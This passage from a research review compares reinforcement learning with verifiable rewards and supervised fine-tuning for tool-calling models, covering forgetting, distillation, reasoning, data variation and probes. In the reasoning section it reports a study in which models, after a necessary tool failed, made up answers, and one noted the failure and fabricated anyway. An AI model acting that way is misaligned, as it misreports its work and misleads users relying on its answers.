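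Chen and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but found that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks after SFT on Countdown puzzles, and none after GRPO. GRPO's optional KL penalty was not the reason, since removing it made little difference in most runs. The other tasks included two safety tests, which suggests that RLVR may be less likely than SFT to erase refusals of harmful requests, though the published average doesn't show the safety results separately.

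If this explanation is right, RLVR will preserve the model's existing habits in choosing between calling a tool, asking a question and refusing, except where the reward discourages them. That helps if the model already asks sensible questions. If it calls tools too readily, as Qian and colleagues' largest model did after a short SFT warm-up, RLVR may preserve that too.

RLVR does not always preserve a model's existing behaviour. GRPO on school mathematics made a model invent more tools, although none of the training problems involved any. Keeping old abilities also doesn't guarantee that a model can apply a new one to unfamiliar tools. To test whether the two are linked, Lin, Sang and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for moving the weights away from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, success on Sokoban puzzles with renamed moves rose from zero in most cases to between 23%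 and 67%, depending on the model and the names. But success with the original names fell by 15 points for both models. Staying close to the starting model therefore helped SFT generalise but made the task itself harder to learn.

### Methods that share only some of RLVR's features

RLVR differs from SFT in several ways, so methods that share only some of those differences can help show which ones might explain better generalisation. The simplest such method is to sample responses from the model, keep the correct ones, and use them for SFT. This trains the model on its own wording but not on its mistakes. Chen and colleagues tried this with samples taken once, before training, and with new samples taken at the start of each pass.

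| Training data | Own responses | Renewed during training | Penalty for wrong responses | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another model's correct responses (SFT) | No | No | No | Severe |
| Own correct responses, sampled once | Yes | No | No | Severe |
| Own correct responses, renewed each pass | Yes | Yes | No | Mild or none |
| REINFORCE | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly small |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small |

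Training on responses from the current model seems to be the decisive factor in limiting forgetting. Penalising mistakes is not necessary, and using responses in the model's own wording is not enough. Shenfeld and colleagues also concluded that penalties are unnecessary, because training only on fresh correct samples behaved much like GRPO on science questions.

The second row doesn't fit the theory in *RL's Razor* well. The starting model's correct responses follow exactly the distribution that the theory identifies as closest, so training on them should cause little forgetting. It may have caused more because SFT repeats a limited number of these samples, so the model could learn their particular wording.

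For tool calling, a developer could therefore sample replies to "Get the weather", keep those that ask a suitable question, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat. This would be simpler than GRPO and might preserve about as much of the model's existing ability. But the results above measure forgetting, so they don't show whether the decision to ask would generalise equally well.

In *on-policy distillation*, the model being trained, called the student, writes its own responses, and a stronger teacher model gives its probabilities for each token. If the student writes "New York" and the teacher gives it a very low probability, training corrects the student at that token. The student therefore learns from its own mistakes, but the training signal comes from the teacher's probabilities instead of a score for the result.

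*ToolOPD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. The tests covered household tasks in a text-based simulation, questions that need a search tool, and online shopping. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Training | Household tasks | Search questions | Shopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
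| None | 0.8 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 29.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| GRPO | 17.5 | 31.6 | 10.9 |
| ToolOPD | 56.9 | 32.4 | 58.6 |

Plain distillation beat GRPO on household tasks, but on the other two it left the model worse than it was before training. Learning from its own responses was therefore not enough to improve the student on those two. The reward for the final result seems to matter as well, although a different teacher might have given better corrections.

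ToolOPD combines distillation with GRPO. After each attempt, the teacher writes a short rule about why it succeeded or failed. Training then gives more weight to the actions whose probability the rule changes in the right direction. ToolOPD estimates that a fifth of the turns in the household tasks accounted for 74.2% of the credit for the outcome. This supports concentrating training on a few decisions, but the estimate comes from the teacher's probabilities, not from changing the actions and observing what happens.

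A teacher can also move the student away from its starting point for no benefit. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares two policies with the same success rate. One matches the teacher, and the other keeps the starting model's proportions among right responses and among wrong ones. The policy that matches the teacher is at least as far from the starting model as the other. If distance predicts forgetting, training a student to write "Could you specify your location?" when it would be more likely to write "Which city?" could make it forget more without improving its decisions.

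None of this directly tests whether a model asks for missing information. In BFCL conversations with a missing parameter, the small model passed 3.0% before training, 2.0% after GRPO and 4.5% after ToolOPD. These results differ by a few conversations out of 200, and the test doesn't score the model's clarifying question.

### Reasoning before acting

In RLVR, the model can write its own reasoning, and the checker usually scores only the action that follows. Training can therefore reinforce whatever reasoning leads that particular model to the right action, such as comparing the request with the schema. This habit should help most with unfamiliar schemas, for which the model has no memorised response. It should help with questions and refusals only if the reward favours them.

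Lin, Sang and colleagues found that adding reasoning to the SFT examples raised Qwen's success on Sokoban puzzles with renamed moves from zero to between 22% and 80%, depending on the names. Qwen also did better on puzzles with more boxes. It copied this reasoning through SFT, so it did not need to develop its own. But the reasoning in the examples came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Reinforcement learning may therefore be a good way to produce reasoning that other models can learn from.

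Whether a model only copies its training examples during SFT seems to depend on how capable it is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that weaker models may imitate the length of the reasoning without learning how to reason. It also finds that performance on other kinds of task first falls during SFT, then recovers and eventually passes the original model's. A comparison that stops SFT early could therefore underestimate how well it generalises.

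Reasoning also has to lead to the right action. When Sun and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to consider whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described the tool call but didn't write a valid one. Reinforcement learning should be able to fix this, since such a response would earn no reward.

RLVR doesn't teach a model to refuse when a necessary tool fails unless refusing is rewarded. Lv and colleagues made a necessary tool fail and provided no alternative. The GRPO model's reasoning often noted the failure, for example by stating that the tool seemed to be unavailable, but the model then made up an answer anyway. The SFT model made up an answer without mentioning the failure. Better reasoning had made the GRPO model more likely to identify the problem, but its training had rewarded only finished tasks.

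### The case for better SFT data

The strongest objection to all four explanations is that SFT may generalise just as well with better data. Lin, Sang and colleagues argue that models ignore new instructions because the instructions never changed during training. If "up" always means up in the training data, the model can predict every label without using the part of the prompt that defines the moves.

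They tested this by giving the models new names for the moves but still scoring them by the old names. Qwen succeeded on 93% of these puzzles and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%, so both models still knew how to solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new names. The researchers then replaced the names in every training example with random words and explained what each word meant in the prompt. The table gives success rates in percent, with the three sets of new names averaged.

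| Training | Qwen, original names | Qwen, new names | Llama, original names | Llama, new names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 98 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| SFT, varied names | 91 | 88 | 91 | 88 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 58 | 99 | 32 |
| SFT, varied names and reasoning | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 |
| SFT warm-up, then GRPO | 90 | 67 | 43 | 19 |

Varying the names almost eliminated the problem without any reasoning or reinforcement learning. This result is relevant to tool calling because function masking in *Hammer* also uses random names. A developer could similarly vary which parameters are required, so that the model has to read the schema to know whether to ask.

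The comparison with GRPO is less convincing. GRPO learned the original task poorly on Llama, and the researchers report no GRPO run with varied names. They also chose the best version of each model by its average score on the tests themselves. On Llama, GRPO still beat the best SFT model at the card game with five cards instead of four, scoring 37% against 23%. The experiment shows that SFT can generalise well to new names, but not that it generalises as well as good reinforcement learning.

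Lv and colleagues tested GRPO and SFT models on altered tools. In one test, they kept a familiar tool name but changed the description to forbid using the tool. In another, they replaced the names with random identifiers. In both, the GRPO model made fewer invalid calls and lost less accuracy than the SFT model. They then replaced 30% of the SFT data with altered examples, which included reworded tool names, error messages and tasks that had become impossible. The next table shows how this changed the SFT model after 800 training steps.

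| Test | Ordinary SFT | SFT with altered examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar name, use forbidden | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| Tool names its replacement | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Order of the tools reversed | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| Refusal after a fatal error | 0.2 | 99.6 |

The first three rows give the change in accuracy relative to ordinary tasks, in percentage points, and the last row gives the refusal rate in percent. Each kind of altered example mostly improved the matching behaviour. Examples of impossible tasks alone raised refusals to 99.2%, while examples of recoverable errors alone raised them only to 1.7%.

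This is strong evidence that SFT's failures with tools come largely from missing examples. It is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the training examples of refusal used the same kind of fatal error as the test. Lv and colleagues also tested requests with necessary information removed, and models trained with ordinary SFT or GRPO rarely declined them. They didn't train a GRPO model on the altered tasks, so we don't know whether it would have learned the same behaviour or applied it more widely.

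Varied data helps only with variations that the developer thinks of. RLVR may need fewer of these if the model finds other useful variations while exploring, but the model is still limited to the tools and requests it is given. When Lv and colleagues reversed the order in which tools had to run, both the SFT and the GRPO model tended to follow the order from training, even though the documentation stated the new order.

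### New abilities or more reliable ones

Another criticism is that RLVR improves a model but may not teach it anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after RLVR, mostly on mathematics and programming. It found that the trained models' reasoning was already among the responses the original models could generate. RLVR made good responses more frequent, but it often reduced the range of problems a model could solve with many attempts. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

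Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, reply that tool use can be different. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool, using the same 200 problems for SFT and GRPO. They then tested each model on 100 questions of each kind, gave it 64 attempts at every question, and counted how many it answered correctly at least once.

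| Kind of question | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

An example of the last kind is a question about the nationality of a film's director, where the model has to find the director first. GRPO gained five of these questions and lost one. If the two models were equally able, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so the evidence for a new ability is weak. The difference from SFT is clearer, because GRPO solved nine questions that SFT didn't and missed only one that SFT solved, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

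Zhai and colleagues conclude that exploration caused the difference, because both methods used the same problems. But the SFT model copied demonstrations that the researchers had built from the dataset's annotations, and better demonstrations might have given a different result. They also found that GRPO mainly improved how the model used the information it retrieved, and did less to change what the model searched for.

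Whether RLVR creates new abilities may not matter much for the choice between calling, asking and refusing. Most models can already write "Which city?" and need to learn when to do so. Making an occasional good decision reliable would be an improvement, and it could generalise if the model already sometimes makes that decision with unfamiliar tools. The criticism matters more for weak models. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) notes that small or poorly prepared models often fail to benefit from reinforcement learning, while good SFT data alone can work well.

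### What the model represents before it answers

Sun and colleagues found that models may already have much of the information they need to decide whether to call a tool. For each of six models, they trained a linear classifier to predict whether the model would fail a task without tools, using the model's internal state just before it began its reply. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It worked even for the Llama models that stopped making valid calls when told to reason first.

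The researchers then used the classifier to choose the opening sentence of the reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%, without changing the model's weights.

If the information is already in the model, training mainly has to connect it to the first few tokens of the response, which either method could do. SFT would need labels made for the particular model, while in RLVR the successes and failures of the model's own rollouts can show what it can do unaided as training proceeds. The reward would also have to include a small penalty for each call, or training would not discourage unnecessary ones.

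The result has limits. A classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, and the classifier may partly rely on simple clues such as very large numbers. Sun and colleagues studied only the choice between calling a tool and answering directly. A model might represent that a multiplication is too hard for it without representing that the user has left out a city the tool needs.

Researchers could test this with matched pairs such as "Get the weather" and "Get weather for San Francisco", using tools absent from training. They would train the classifier on the internal states of the original model, the SFT model and the RLVR model. If it separated complete from incomplete requests equally well in all three, but only the RLVR model asked the right questions, RLVR would have improved how the model used information it already had. If the classifier worked only on the RLVR model, RLVR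 would have taught the model to recognise that something was missing.
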